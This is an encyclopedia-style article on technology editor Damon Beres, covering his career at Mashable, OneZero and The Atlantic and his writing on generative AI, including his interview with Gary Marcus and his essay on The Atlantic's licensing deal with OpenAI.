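# Damon Beres: career as a technology editor and writing on AI

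## From HuffPost and Mashable to OneZero, up to 2022

Damon Beres is an American journalist and technology editor. He worked at The Huffington Post (now HuffPost) and Mashable in the 2010s, then co-founded and ran OneZero, Medium's technology and science publication. He joined The Atlantic as a senior editor in August 2022. Technology editors choose which companies, products and ideas to cover, commission articles about them and edit the drafts. Some, including Beres, also write. Most editing carries no byline, so the public record of an editor's career tends to consist of job titles and articles under other people's names.

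Much of Beres's work at The Atlantic has concerned generative AI, software that produces text, images or other material from patterns learned in large collections of existing work. Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer typed or spoken questions in ordinary language, and a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact is called a hallucination. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three months after Beres changed jobs. The AI company that figures most in his earlier career was a surveillance company.

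### New York newsrooms and Mashable

Beres studied journalism and sociology at New York University. Early in his career, he was a web writer at the cable channel NY1 News and an associate editor at Reader's Digest (Ahmed, 2021, *Unfinished Media hires Beres as editor-in-chief*). He also worked at Hearst, the magazine and newspaper group (Roush, 2016, *Mashable hires Beres as deputy tech editor*). Neither article gives dates for these jobs; both appeared in Talking Biz News, a site that tracks hirings and departures in business journalism. Beres first covered technology at Reader's Digest (Roush, 2021, *Beres, editor in chief of OneZero, accepts Medium’s buyout offer*). In 2014 he joined The Huffington Post, where he became senior technology editor.

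There is little information about Beres's years at the Huffington Post. In wording that reads like a staff biography, Roush credited Beres with "influential coverage" of Apple and electronic waste, but named no article and gave no example of the influence.

Mashable, a New York-based news site, announced on July 27, 2016 that Beres would become its deputy tech editor on August 16. He would report to technology editor Pete Pachal, who was responsible for the site's voice on everything "from self-driving cars to self-destructing texts", according to Digital Summit's short profile *Pete Pachal*. In the announcement, chief content officer Gregory Gittrich praised Mashable's tech coverage at some length but said little about Beres.

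Beres was responsible for Mashable's channel on Snapchat Discover, a section of the messaging app where publishers posted short, heavily visual stories for phone readers. According to Ragan's profile *Damon Beres*, the most concrete account of the job, he directed the channel's coverage and managed each day's production from start to finish. He chose the stories and their images or video, wrote the cover lines (the few words on an opening screen that persuade someone to keep going), and wrote and edited the copy. He also wrote for Mashable about social networks, video games, energy storage and the "Internet of Things" (everyday objects with an internet connection). Mashable could reach the Snapchat channel's audience only through another company's app, a kind of dependence that Beres later criticised.

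He later became director of editorial programming and then executive editor. Ahmed listed the posts in that order but gave no dates. In October 2016, Mashable had just made Jessica Coen its executive editor (Poynter, 2016), so Beres presumably took the title later.

One claim repeated in three notices shows how far to trust them on anything beyond posts and dates. In March 2021, Roush wrote that Beres had directed Mashable's "industry-leading" Snapchat Discover story, that millions of people had read it, and that Digiday, a trade publication, cited it when Mashable won "the agency's" award for most innovative publisher. Four months later, Ahmed also mentioned "the agency's" award but left out Digiday, so the agency was unnamed. *The Atlantic hires Beres as senior editor for tech coverage* (Roush, 2022) repeated Ahmed's sentence word for word. On this point, the three notices amount to roughly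 one source, which probably goes back to an employer or to Beres.

### OneZero

Medium launched OneZero in 2019. Evan Williams, a co-founder of Twitter, had started Medium in 2012 as a place where anyone could publish, and had since changed course on professional journalism more than once. As late as 2018, according to CJR's *Medium has pivoted so many times it has now come full circle* (2021), Williams wrote that the company had no writers on staff and did not plan to add any. A year later he was inviting editors to start publications. OneZero was the first of Medium's own publications. According to Geek News Central's *Medium Offers Buyouts to its Editorial Team* (2021), the company launched seven magazine-style titles within the next nine months. They included Elemental, on health, and Zora, for women of color.

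In *OneZero Debuts As Medium’s New Tech And Science Publication*, Seale described OneZero as a mix of quick analysis by expert writers and long features on unexpected parts of digital life, for readers who worked in technology and science or cared a lot about them. Medium had seen interest in those subjects grow. Siobhan O'Connor, its head of editorial, argued that Medium had an advantage over an ordinary magazine because experts were already posting on the platform, and editors could draw them into the conversation of the day or the month.

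Beres was co-founder and editor-in-chief of OneZero, a magazine on Medium. There was money for freelancers at first. In Platformer's *The mess at Medium*, a newsletter investigation for which Casey Newton interviewed 14 current and former employees, one Medium editor recalled the joy of being able to offer freelancers $1 a word, more than at previous jobs. Readers paid $5 a month or $50 a year for the whole of Medium, so OneZero had no subscription income that was plainly its own.

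OneZero covered AI from early on. In May 2019 it hired Dave Gershgorn, the AI reporter at the business site Quartz, as Roush (2019) reported in *Quartz’s Gershgorn hired by Medium to write for its tech publication*. Gershgorn announced that he would be "doubling down" on AI and wanted to cover where it meets society and government. An editor-in-chief would normally have a say in such a hire, though Roush did not report who made it. By 2021 the OneZero team was also responsible for two sister publications, Debugger and Future Human.

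The best-documented work from Beres's time is Matt Stroud's April 2020 investigation of Banjo, a company that sold AI surveillance, had backing from the Japanese investor SoftBank and held contracts with state agencies in Utah. Stroud found court testimony from the early 1990s that tied Damien Patton, Banjo's founder and chief executive, to the Ku Klux Klan. Smith (2020) recounted in *Surveillance CEO resigns following reports of neo-Nazi past* that in June 1990, when Patton was 17, he drove a Klan leader to a synagogue in Nashville, where the leader fired at the building with a TEC-9 pistol but hit no one.

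Patton, who said he was deeply ashamed, had resigned by May 12, and Banjo's chief technology officer was to replace him, according to The Register's *CEO of AI surveillance upstart Banjo walks the plank* (2020). The Utah attorney general's office suspended a contract worth at least $750,000, and the firm reportedly lost another, worth $20.8 million, with the state's Department of Public Safety. Both figures come from Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI.

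Stroud's report is much better evidence of influence than a phrase in a hiring notice, because a resignation and a suspended contract followed within about a month. It is evidence first about Stroud and then about OneZero. Beres may have proposed the story, edited it line by line or simply approved it, but such details are rarely published. Stroud exposed the past of the man who ran a surveillance company, which bears on whether a state should trust him with public data. Whether the software worked and whom it harmed are separate questions.

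In August 2020, OneZero published an article by Sarah Kessler about Uber, Lyft and the franchise model. California's attorney general and several city attorneys had sued both companies that spring for treating drivers as independent contractors, arguing that the law made them employees. On August 10 a judge granted an injunction ordering the companies to comply, pending appeal. Franchising offered a possible way to avoid employing the drivers. The company would license its name and software to small local businesses, which would deal with the drivers. *The Pitfalls of Uber and Lyft as Franchisors*, published on the labour law blog OnLabor, described a precedent. After an appeals court found that FedEx drivers were employees under California law, FedEx rewrote their contracts to turn them into something like franchise businesses, to avoid both employment status and a possible union. OnLabor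 judged the results for the workers to be dire.

One article deals with court records and state contracts, the other with who counts as an employee. Both treat a technology company as an institution with power over people who may never have chosen to deal with it. Two articles from two years of output are too few to show an editor's whole outlook. Ahmed's notice lists outlets that cited the team's work, including The New York Times, The Washington Post and the Guardian, but gives no examples.

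### Medium changes course

On March 23, 2021, Williams told Medium's staff that the company would cut the budgets of its own publications and move the money to independent writers on the platform. O'Connor was leaving. Everyone in editorial, about 75 people by Platformer's count, could take a buyout of five months' salary and six months of health benefits. They had until April 2 to decide, according to The Hill's *Medium offers entire editorial staff buyouts*.

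Williams gave his reasons in a long email quoted in Jordan News' *Medium offers buyouts to editorial employees*. He had not expected the publications to pay for themselves quickly, but had bet that each would build a loyal audience and so enlarge Medium's subscriber base. Instead, he wrote, the subscriber base had grown and the publications' audiences had not. Many individual stories had drawn large readerships and earned more than they cost, but the "hit rate" was too low. Medium had around 725,000 paying subscribers, up from roughly 400,000 in 2019, according to Axios' *Medium has roughly 725k subscribers and nobody knows what's next* (2021), and had hoped for at least a million by 2020. At $50 a year, 725,000 subscriptions would bring in about $36 million, close to the annual revenue of more than $35 million reported by Platformer's sources. That would be good revenue for a magazine company,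 but Medium had raised $132 million in venture capital, the last of it in 2016, and Williams had been covering its costs with his own money since then.

The employees who spoke to Platformer gave a different account. They said paid subscriptions had stopped growing in 2020, which is hard to reconcile with Williams's email. Budget cuts began barely a year into the experiment and continued until editors who had joined to build full publications were pleading for enough money to buy a handful of freelance stories a week. Medium did little to market the magazines. Managers told journalists not to worry about traffic or conversions, but the journalists then learned that low conversions had counted against them. A union drive also failed by one vote a few weeks before the announcement. Colleagues said Williams had taken the drive personally, and CJR relayed a report in The Information that the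 company had linked the buyouts to it.

The employees' account supports Williams on one point. Ordinary users' posts, which people found through Google and Facebook, turned free readers into paying ones more reliably than the expensive journalism did. That is a serious problem for a business that depends on subscriptions. But Medium first justified professional writing by arguing that it would cast a "halo" over everything else and make the whole site seem worth paying for. Counting which article a reader was on when they subscribed cannot measure that effect. The conversion figures were therefore a reason to doubt the magazines, but not proof that they had failed at their original purpose.

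Beres took the buyout within days. Roush reported the decision on March 26 and gave Beres's last day as April 7. On Twitter, Beres called running OneZero "the greatest joy and privilege of my professional life" and said it was time to move on because the company was following a new path. In those remarks, Beres did not say why the magazines had ended. The complaints in Platformer came mostly from unnamed staff, and there is no basis for attributing any of them to Beres.

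Tony Stubblebine, who replaced Williams as Medium's chief executive in 2022, was more direct about the strategy. He said the fundamental mistake was "thinking that journalism was where Medium was going to shine" (Newton, 2022, *Medium’s new CEO on the company’s journalism mistakes*). His background made this view likely. Before taking over, he had been the platform's largest publishing partner through an outlet called Better Humans (Albergotti, 2024, *What Medium’s CEO has learned about technology and journalism*).

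His remark concerns what Medium was good for, not the quality of OneZero's articles. Cutting back the magazines did not fix the company's problems. In 2022, a year after the buyouts, Medium was losing subscribers and more than $2.5 million a month, and low-quality clickbait had taken over much of the site, according to AdExchanger's *Why Medium Said No To Easy Ad Money*. It became profitable only after Stubblebine had laid off staff, cut server costs, restructured investor loans and dealt with the clickbait. Professional journalism may well have been a poor fit for Medium, but it is very unlikely to have been the business's only problem.

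### Unfinished Media

On July 8, 2021, three months after Beres left OneZero, Ahmed reported that an organisation called Unfinished had hired him as editor-in-chief of its publication, Unfinished Media. Ahmed described it only as "a new brand focused on tech and society" and didn't say who was funding it, how often it would publish or what its first articles would be. Most of the notice covers Beres's earlier jobs. The subject was at least close to OneZero's, and Beres was again running a publication at or near its beginning.

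The post lasted about a year. The Atlantic hired Beres in August 2022. In a notice about the hire, Roush still called Unfinished Media a new brand, in the same words Ahmed had used thirteen months earlier, and mentioned nothing it had published.

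## Technology editor at The Atlantic and its AI newsletter

The Atlantic hired Beres to edit stories about technology in general. Roush reported the appointment on August 15, 2022, and described the job as senior editor "focused on technology coverage". Editor & Publisher's *The Atlantic announces hire of Charlie Warzel as staff writer* described the job in almost the same words and placed Beres on the magazine's science, technology and health desk. Neither article mentioned AI, but the job began three months before ChatGPT appeared.

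The second article was mainly about Warzel, who was to write about online extremism and the most powerful technology platforms. In a note to staff, deputy editor Paul Bisceglio praised Warzel's ability to "cut through the Silicon Valley hype". The remark gives some idea of what the magazine wanted from its technology coverage around the time Beres arrived, though Bisceglio was describing Warzel, not Beres.

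It is less clear when Beres began to focus on AI. By November 2023 he was writing for The Atlantic's AI newsletter, and that December he signed an issue as "senior editor", the title he was hired with. That title doesn't show whether the magazine gave him AI as a separate responsibility or the subject gradually took up more of his work as a technology editor.

### Atlantic Intelligence

The newsletter, Atlantic Intelligence, began in November 2023 as an eight-week series. In a note at the top of the December issue, the magazine promised that its "leading thinkers on AI" would help readers understand the technology's "complexity and opportunities". The note is promotional and doesn't mention risk, which takes up most of the issue.

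In each short issue, a writer introduced a subject in a few paragraphs, or interviewed someone about it, and directed readers to articles in The Atlantic. The December issue had an introduction by Beres, an edited interview, a section for related stories and a postscript. The postscript mentioned that the magazine's critic David Sims had named *Oppenheimer* the best film of the year, and that its director, Christopher Nolan, had told Ross Andersen why he had not made a film about AI. The newsletter also promoted the rest of the magazine, and a writer's choice of subject depended partly on what The Atlantic had just published.

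The eight-week series would have finished around the end of the year, but it continued. In the June 20 issue, reposted on a blog as *Why AI is real hazard*, Atlantic staff writer Matteo Wong (2025) sorted people's experiences with generative AI into three kinds. Sometimes the software does something brilliant, such as solving a hard mathematics problem, sometimes it saves a little work, such as taking notes during a video call, and sometimes it fails completely. Wong argued that technology companies were using the first two kinds to justify putting AI into search, shopping, education and government, while the third kind persisted.

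Wong mainly argued that these failures come from the way chatbots are designed, so repairs can reduce them but never guarantee a correct answer. Because a chatbot works from patterns, it can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. This explains why errors are always possible but not how common they are, which a person deciding whether to rely on a chatbot also needs to know. Wong worried that the products work well enough for people to come to depend on them, but not consistently enough to justify it.

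The issue repeatedly quoted an article Wong had published that week, probably the one discussed in Bucknell University's *The Entire Internet is Reverting to Beta*. That post opens with the example of a car that isn't ready for the road because it occasionally accelerates when it should brake. The post takes from the article that people forgive mistakes in AI that they would not forgive in one another.

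Beres also wrote an issue about TikTok that Big Medium quoted. It is unclear whether Atlantic Intelligence still runs in late 2026 and, if so, who is in charge of it.

### "Generative AI Is Confusing Google"

The November 9, 2023, issue, *Generative AI Is Confusing Google*, starts with Beres asking ChatGPT how to clean a humidifier. A year earlier, most people would have typed that question into a search engine and gotten a list of pages, where they could see who wrote each one. A chatbot gives a single answer in its own words, usually with less information about where the advice came from.

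Another problem was that text from chatbots was getting into search results. The Atlantic's Caroline Mimbs Nyce wrote that month about a case in which Google displayed a nonsensical answer to a question about Kenya. Mazur (2023), in *Emergent Mind in The Atlantic*, quoted her account of how it got there. ChatGPT wrote the text, which appeared on a website called Emergent Mind. Someone quoted the website on Hacker News, a technology message board. Google's software then took the passage from Hacker News and presented it as a featured answer, the short extract above the ordinary results.

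The people in this sequence may not have been trying to fool Google. The text lost some context each time someone copied it, until readers saw only a confident statement with Google's name at the top of the page. False text could therefore spread through search without the "bad actors" who worried Marcus in the next issue discussed here, though a single case can't show how often this happened.

Matt Mazur, whom Nyce interviewed for the story, also said it began when an editor at The Atlantic saw the wrong answer and asked Nyce to look into it. Mazur did not name the editor. Beres is an obvious candidate because he edited technology stories and wrote a newsletter on nearly the same subject that month, but he was not the only editor there.

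In the Kenya case, Google had repeated a mistake from another company's chatbot. It has since added its own AI-generated answers, called AI Overviews, to search. While Wong was writing the June 2025 issue, one of them incorrectly gave the year as 2024.

### The interview with Gary Marcus

A month after the humidifier issue, Beres (2023) interviewed Gary Marcus in *AI's 'Fog of War'*. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, had urged the US Senate to regulate AI. In March 2023, he had written in The Atlantic that society was heading for an "information-sphere disaster". He expected people with bad intentions to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to run armies of increasingly sophisticated bots.

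Beres wanted to know how that warning looked after an eventful six weeks. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI oversight. OpenAI had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and rehired him within days. Google had just released Gemini, its competitor to OpenAI's GPT-4.

In his introduction, Beres told readers that Marcus had founded AI companies and had looked into starting another. This was worth disclosing because a critic of today's leading systems may also hope to sell a different kind. Beres pointed out that the catastrophe Marcus and others had warned of had not happened. He wrote that it might still be coming, through interference in the 2024 election or models with dangerous new abilities, or that fears of existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) might themselves have become a form of AI hype. He did not choose between these possibilities, writing that his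 opinions "seem to shift by the day."

He began by asking how the March article had aged. Marcus thought its main concerns still stood. Language models still hallucinated, and people kept emailing him examples from the newest ones. He also feared that someone would use the models to spread misinformation, because they were not smart enough to recognise when a user was abusing them. He still thought it reasonable to expect an effect on the 2024 elections.

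Marcus said the White House had done what it could with Biden's order, but the executive branch does not make law and the order had no real means of enforcement. He wanted an approval process like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines. A company would have to show that a system was safe before releasing it on a very large scale, outside scientists would take part in the review, and audits would follow the release. He was thinking partly about later systems, since he saw GPT-4 as a "dress rehearsal" for AI that could reason and understand the world, and he wanted the rules ready before that AI arrived.

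Beres asked Marcus what change he realistically expected, given that Marcus had written that week that progress might be levelling off because no GPT-5 had appeared despite obvious demand for one. Marcus replied that generative AI was only one kind of AI and might be close to a plateau. He argued that Google had practically unlimited money, yet Gemini was not dramatically better than GPT-4, probably because Google did not know how to make it so. But he said that science often moves in fits and starts, and he expected the AI of 2023 to look as dated in fifteen years as a flip phone.

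The answer removes the contradiction. One method can stall while the field finds others, and a law should cover those too. His evidence for a plateau was much weaker. He drew a conclusion about a whole technology from one product in the week of its release, and time and computer chips limit a new model as well as money.

Beres next asked how anyone could write a law for a technology whose future form nobody knew. Marcus proposed a national agency that could adjust its rules without waiting for Congress. Scientists would decide which models were dangerous enough to need the strictest regulation, and would revise the criteria as the technology changed. He also wanted a Cabinet-level AI office and a global body through which countries could share information and records of AI incidents. The agency is a sensible way to keep rules up to date, but Congress would first have to create it, and Marcus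 admitted that he saw no willingness in Washington to do so.

Beres put the most of his own thinking into the last question. He said harmful AI products had existed for years, citing social-media algorithms that promote bad content and facial-recognition products that "feel unethical" or that police misuse, and asked whether generative AI was really so different. He had reason to ask, having edited OneZero when it exposed the past of a surveillance company's founder.

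Marcus objected to the quarrel between people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about its distant ones. He compared it to a fight between people who work on car accidents and people trying to cure cancer. He said generative AI makes many existing problems worse because it is a "black box", a system whose workings people cannot follow. Engineers using some older methods could find out what the software was doing or make an educated guess about whether it was biased. Nobody could predict or explain what generative AI would produce, he said, and the companies were not eager to share their data. He called the result a "fog of war".

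That only partly answers Beres, because modern facial recognition and social-media feeds also rely heavily on neural networks, which are hard to interpret, and their owners have been secretive too. Opacity distinguishes generative AI from older, simpler software much more than from the two products Beres had named. Marcus's point about unpredictability was stronger, since a chatbot can produce a false statement about almost anything, while a face-matching program can return the wrong person.

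In January 2025, after the interview, President Trump revoked Biden's order, which supports Marcus's point that the order was a weak substitute for law. The plateau did not arrive. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and later GPT-6, Google has reached Gemini 4, and these systems can do long programming jobs and advanced mathematics that were far beyond GPT-4.

Marcus has not changed his position. AFP's *Generative AI's most prominent skeptic doubles down* (2025) contrasted him with Altman. The two had sat together at a Senate hearing in 2023 and both asked politicians to consider regulation, but Altman had since stopped calling for caution. Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page lists a February 2025 commentary arguing that "pure scaling", or making models ever larger, had failed to produce artificial general intelligence. It also lists one from May 2026 in which Marcus, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Stephen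 Henriques counted 1,200 AI bills in the United States and complained that there was no good test for any of them. Marcus had told Beres in 2023 that scientists should be the ones to devise such a test.

### Reading an editor's choices

Marcus's language also shaped how The Atlantic presented the interview. "Fog of war" in the headline is his phrase, and the heading above the conversation, "No Idea What's Going On", is nearly his. The question below the headline, about how institutions can protect Americans from a technology "no one fully understands", presupposes his argument about black boxes. The introduction shows that Beres had not made up his mind. Someone who read only the headline and those other lines might think he shared Marcus's alarm, but magazine writers often do not choose their own headlines.

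Still, Beres's choices as an editor suggest what interested him and what he thought readers would want answered. He returned to Marcus nine months after the March article and asked about the possible plateau, which was awkward for Marcus. He also brought up harms unrelated to chatbots. These choices are poor evidence of what he believed, because an interviewer can raise an objection without sharing it. The errors of generative AI come up in both of his 2023 issues and in Wong's, but three issues are a small part of a newsletter that ran for more than a year and a half, and the argument in the third is Wong's own.

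Readers learn even less about an editor's work from an article when no one says who edited it. One example is The Atlantic's most prominent AI investigation of the period, in which Alex Reisner reported in 2023 that prominent generative AI systems had been trained on more than 190,000 pirated books. The novelists Margaret Atwood and Stephen King responded in the magazine. Reisner, who has a background in programming, later created AI Watchdog, a project The Atlantic launched in 2025.

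*Reisner named staff writer at The Atlantic* (Roush, 2025) reprinted the announcement by Jeffrey Goldberg, the magazine's editor in chief, who called Reisner the "mastermind" of AI Watchdog and the foremost investigator of AI's hidden training data. Beres was a technology editor at the magazine when the 2023 story appeared and may have worked on it, but the announcement does not say who edited Reisner's work. The story raised the question of what AI companies owe the people whose writing they use. The Atlantic gained a financial interest in that question in 2024, when it signed a deal with OpenAI.

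## What Beres has written and said about AI companies

Beres responded to The Atlantic's deal with OpenAI in *A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI* (2024), published on May 29, the day the magazine announced the deal. The signed essay gave his own opinion of his employer's new business partner.

### What The Atlantic agreed to

According to OpenAI's *A content and product partnership with The Atlantic* (2024), ChatGPT would draw on the magazine's articles, and answers that used them would name The Atlantic and link to the full piece. The magazine's product team would get privileged access to OpenAI's technology and give feedback in return. The magazine was also building an experimental website, Atlantic Labs, to try out AI tools for readers. In its press release, The Atlantic (2024) added that the editorial team would have no part in Labs and that AI was not creating the magazine's journalism.

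OpenAI's announcement did not mention training. In July, The Atlantic's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, told Nilay Patel, who runs The Verge, that OpenAI could train its models on Atlantic articles for two years, with some limits on what the models could output (*Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI*, The Verge, 2024). The Atlantic also received credits to spend on OpenAI's software, a place in a search product OpenAI had promised but not yet launched, and a way to report problems. Thompson would not say how much OpenAI was paying. He said the money mattered to the magazine's revenue in 2024 and 2025 and that nobody should count on it for 2026. A week before The Atlantic signed, News Corp signed a deal reportedly worth $250 million over five years, according to GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI*.

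Beres wrote mainly about articles appearing in ChatGPT's answers. He mentioned training under the deal only to say that publishers might help improve the models. He may not have known the terms. In a statement that month, The Atlantic Union complained that employees had learned of an "opaque" agreement largely from outside sources, and that neither company would answer questions about it. Beres got some answers from Thompson and Anna Bross, the magazine's head of communications, but OpenAI did not reply to him.

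### The Facebook precedent

Beres began by saying that AI companies had trained their software on enormous amounts of work without asking the people who made it. He added that generative AI made it easier to spread convincing fakes and child sexual abuse material, and that OpenAI had behaved erratically in its hurry to grow. Meanwhile, journalism had lost several thousand jobs in a year and a half. Beres did not blame AI for those losses, but they help explain why publishers would take money from a company that some of them were suing.

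The essay argues mainly by comparing AI companies with earlier technology companies. Beres argued that because anyone can publish online, publishers have had to compete for readers, usually by following whichever platform was largest. The platforms spread material without trying to establish whether it was true. Publishers wrote clickbait headlines because those did well on social media, and padded pages with search terms because Google ranked those pages higher. *Journalism Zero*, a Columbia Journalism Review report on news organisations and platforms, quotes a publisher who looked back on that period as "a distraction". Beres had some experience of it himself. He had run Mashable's Snapchat channel and then lost OneZero when Medium retreated from journalism.

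His example was BuzzFeed. In 2016 Facebook was paying the company to use its new live video service, and BuzzFeed staff broadcast themselves stretching rubber bands around a watermelon until it burst. Facebook later lost interest in such partnerships and ended them. By the time Beres wrote, BuzzFeed's value had fallen from $1.7 billion in 2016 to roughly $100 million, while Facebook's parent company, Meta, was worth about $1.2 trillion.

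The numbers can't show how much of BuzzFeed's decline came from Facebook. BuzzFeed could have lost value for many reasons over eight years, and its private valuation during a boom may have been too high to begin with. The example is more useful as a warning about who decides when a partnership ends.

Thompson told Beres that publishers had gone wrong by betting their businesses on Facebook Live, and that The Atlantic would publish the same stories with or without OpenAI. He told Patel that a magazine is like a river, with editors upstream choosing the stories and business staff downstream finding readers for them. In his view, publishers' worst mistake was letting Facebook and Google move upstream, so that editors changed stories to please them.

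That answer works well for the watermelon video, which existed because Facebook paid for live video, but less well for clickbait. Most publishers that wrote headlines for Facebook or padded pages for Google had no contract requiring it; they did it to reach readers. If many people start finding articles through chatbots, publishers will have the same incentive, including those that never signed a deal with OpenAI.

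### Sign, sue or refuse

Beres also quoted Jessica Lessin, chief executive of the technology news site The Information, who wanted publishers to protect their archives and "have the integrity to say no." The Atlantic had published her essay days before it announced the deal. In it, according to GZERO Media, she called the agreements a "huge mistake" that amounted to "absolving AI companies of theft." Beres cited her as someone with a harsher view of OpenAI, but he never told The Atlantic to cancel the deal.

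Thompson agreed with Lessin that OpenAI had taken articles without permission and that publishers should be paid, but they disagreed about how to get the money. He had chosen OpenAI's offer after comparing it with the likely cost and proceeds of a lawsuit. He thought the magazine's billionaire owner, Laurene Powell Jobs, would have backed a lawsuit if he had made a case for one, and he kept open the possibility of suing other AI companies. Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) similarly suggested that some deals might bring publishers as much money as a legal settlement, and much sooner.

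He also argued that signing would help The New York Times, which had sued OpenAI in December 2023. American courts sometimes allow copying without permission as "fair use", and one factor is whether the copying harms the market for the original. If publishers already sell licences to train on their articles, a judge can see a market that unlicensed training might damage. The argument is reasonable but partly circular, because a lost licence fee is only a loss if the AI company needed a licence. Thompson said the Times case would depend on many things more important than this.

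Since then, some publishers have both signed deals with AI companies and sued them. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker kept by a public relations firm, counts more than 40 deals and lists five companies, including News Corp and CNN, that license their work to one AI company while suing another. The Times, also among the five, reportedly earns $20 million to $25 million a year from Amazon, and its case against OpenAI had not come to trial as of November 2026. The Brazilian newspaper Folha sued OpenAI in 2025 and settled the following year by signing a deal. Lessin's advice to refuse looks stronger now than it did in 2024, since a publisher that refuses a deal can still sign one later, possibly on better terms.

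### False attributions and retrieval

Beres asked readers to imagine a chatbot that attributes made-up ideas to real journalists, and to consider whether anyone would check and who might be harmed. He could have cited a real complaint, since eight newspapers owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital had sued OpenAI and Microsoft a month earlier. According to Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, an executive at the newspapers' parent companies said ChatGPT had falsely credited The Mercury News with recommending disinfectant injections for COVID, and The Denver Post with research showing that smoking cures asthma. In a later suit, publishers including Politico and Vox Media accused another AI company, Cohere, of producing fake articles under their names. The suits suggest that Beres's worry was plausible, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens, because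 lawyers choose the worst examples they can find.

According to Bross, the deal offered two protections. The Atlantic could report hallucinations directly to OpenAI, and readers who doubted an answer could follow the link to the article. Neither stops false answers from appearing, and the link helps only if readers make the effort to use it, which Beres doubted they would.

Beres saw more promise in retrieval-augmented generation. In this technique, software searches a collection of documents, such as a news archive, for passages related to a question, then gives them to the model along with the question to use in its answer. The chatbot can therefore use articles published after its training ended and show where its information came from. He thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot had become fairly good at summarising and citing sources.

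He called this only a partial remedy, with good reason. The search can find a bad passage, as Google's did when it repeated a chatbot's nonsense about Kenya. Even when the passage is good, the model may change its meaning.

The Atlantic's staff found a related problem within two months. Harrison Dupré reported in *The Atlantic’s Staff Is Furious About Its Deal With OpenAI* that they complained ChatGPT made up links to partner publications, including their own, and sent readers to sites that had summarised Atlantic stories. ChatGPT was probably composing some links the way it composes sentences, since a program that copied the address of a page it had retrieved should not get the address wrong. The staff of Business Insider, whose owner had signed with OpenAI earlier, worried that OpenAI might be "downplaying rather than elevating" their work, as quoted by Nieman Lab, which covers the news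 business.

At the end of the essay, Beres admitted that he was "no soothsayer" and that generative AI might turn out to be fine, even useful. But he concluded that because language models predict what comes next and do not look up facts, the path they offered journalism "may well be a dead end." His reasoning supports a narrower conclusion, that readers should be careful with the answers. People may keep using an unreliable product, and AI companies may keep paying publishers to improve it. Whether the arrangement works for publishers depends at least as much on whether people still visit their sites.

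### Who visits the magazine

Beres asked Bross whether ChatGPT might give away what subscribers pay for. She replied that OpenAI could not reproduce whole articles or long extracts, and that what it displayed could not go beyond fair use. Those limits protect the magazine's wording much more than its facts and ideas, which copyright does not cover. A chatbot could explain the main finding of an Atlantic investigation in different words, stay within those limits and leave the reader with no reason to click through to the article.

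By September 2026 this was a common complaint. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) described chatbots summarising publishers' work "often without a single click", and noted that training was becoming less prominent in the deals. Pete Pachal, Beres's former boss at Mashable, runs the site.

Beres's colleague Charlie Warzel had anticipated this in June 2024. After talking to executives who had negotiated with OpenAI, he wrote that the company cared less about training data than about live access to news for its search tools, according to an extract in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024). Beres had therefore concentrated on the more important part of the deal when he said little about training.

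When the British parenting site Mumsnet began legal action against OpenAI in 2024, its founder, Justine Roberts, said that Google also copies websites but sends visitors back to them, while chatbots are meant to make the visit unnecessary. Thompson hoped instead that ChatGPT would send more readers to The Atlantic.

### The staff letter and the editorial wall

Slashdot's *Journalists at 'The Atlantic' Demand Assurances Their Jobs Will Be Protected* reported, citing The Washington Post, that nearly 60 Atlantic journalists signed the letter about the links. They also objected that OpenAI, in defending itself against The New York Times, had demanded reporters' notes. But their main request concerned their own jobs. The union had been negotiating a contract since 2022 and wanted it to include protections against AI. The Atlantic offered not to publish AI-made material without human review, but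 union negotiators said it had refused to promise that AI would not replace employees.

In his essay, Beres asked what the deal might do to readers, to the web and to the magazine's standing. He did not ask what say employees would have, as the union did in its letter. Both objected to the same partner, but that is no reason to attribute the union's demands to Beres.

A competitor, Harper's Magazine (2024), also criticized The Atlantic. It put The Atlantic's logo on the cover of its October issue, under those of Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple, and called The Atlantic "a tool of OpenAI". It cited the partnership, which it said let ChatGPT mine every word The Atlantic had published. Harper's did not show that OpenAI had influenced any article.

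Beres had addressed that suspicion in a parenthesis, telling readers that the editorial team does not report to Thompson and that business partnerships do not influence stories, "including this one." The essay is some evidence for this, since it compared the company's new partner to the devil on the day of the announcement. A harder test would be an expensive investigation of OpenAI or a story that put the deal's renewal at risk.

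The separation became less clear after Thompson began hosting a podcast about AI. Tani (2026) reported in *CEO’s podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic* that the podcast had caused friction at the magazine. Thompson makes it outside the newsroom and tells listeners so, but he has interviewed prominent guests including Sam Altman of OpenAI, and staff complained about his bookings, according to Owens (2026) in *The Atlantic’s CEO enters his influencer era*. Beres's disclosure covered who gives orders to editors, but not the possibility that the chief executive would interview people those editors cover.

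### After the first two years

Thompson had told Patel that OpenAI would destroy its copy of The Atlantic's articles when the two years ended. He said the company trains each new model on new data, so it would need another deal by the time it reached GPT-6. But deleting the articles would not remove what models trained during the two years had already learned, and if OpenAI used text from those models to train later ones, it could keep some of the benefit after the contract ended.

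The two years ended around May 2026, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6. It is unclear whether the companies renewed the training agreement. Everything-PR still listed The Atlantic as a partner on November 26, but such a list of announced deals is weak evidence that any one deal remains in force. Another publisher, Future (2026), did announce a renewal, saying on December 3 that its specialist news and lifestyle articles would continue to appear in ChatGPT. The Atlantic had also joined more than 500 publications in a separate arrangement with ProRata.ai, which shares half of its answer engine's revenue with publishers.

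The Atlantic has not declined as BuzzFeed did. It had just passed one million subscriptions when it signed with OpenAI, and by September 2026 it was profitable and had 1.6 million subscribers, according to Kafka in *The Atlantic’s CEO on AI, Billionaire Owners, and Moonlighting as a Creator*. These figures suggest that the magazine avoided the dependence Beres warned about, because readers who pay it directly are worth more to it when a technology company withdraws. They do not show that the OpenAI deal helped.

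### TikTok, Bluesky and *Easy Mode*

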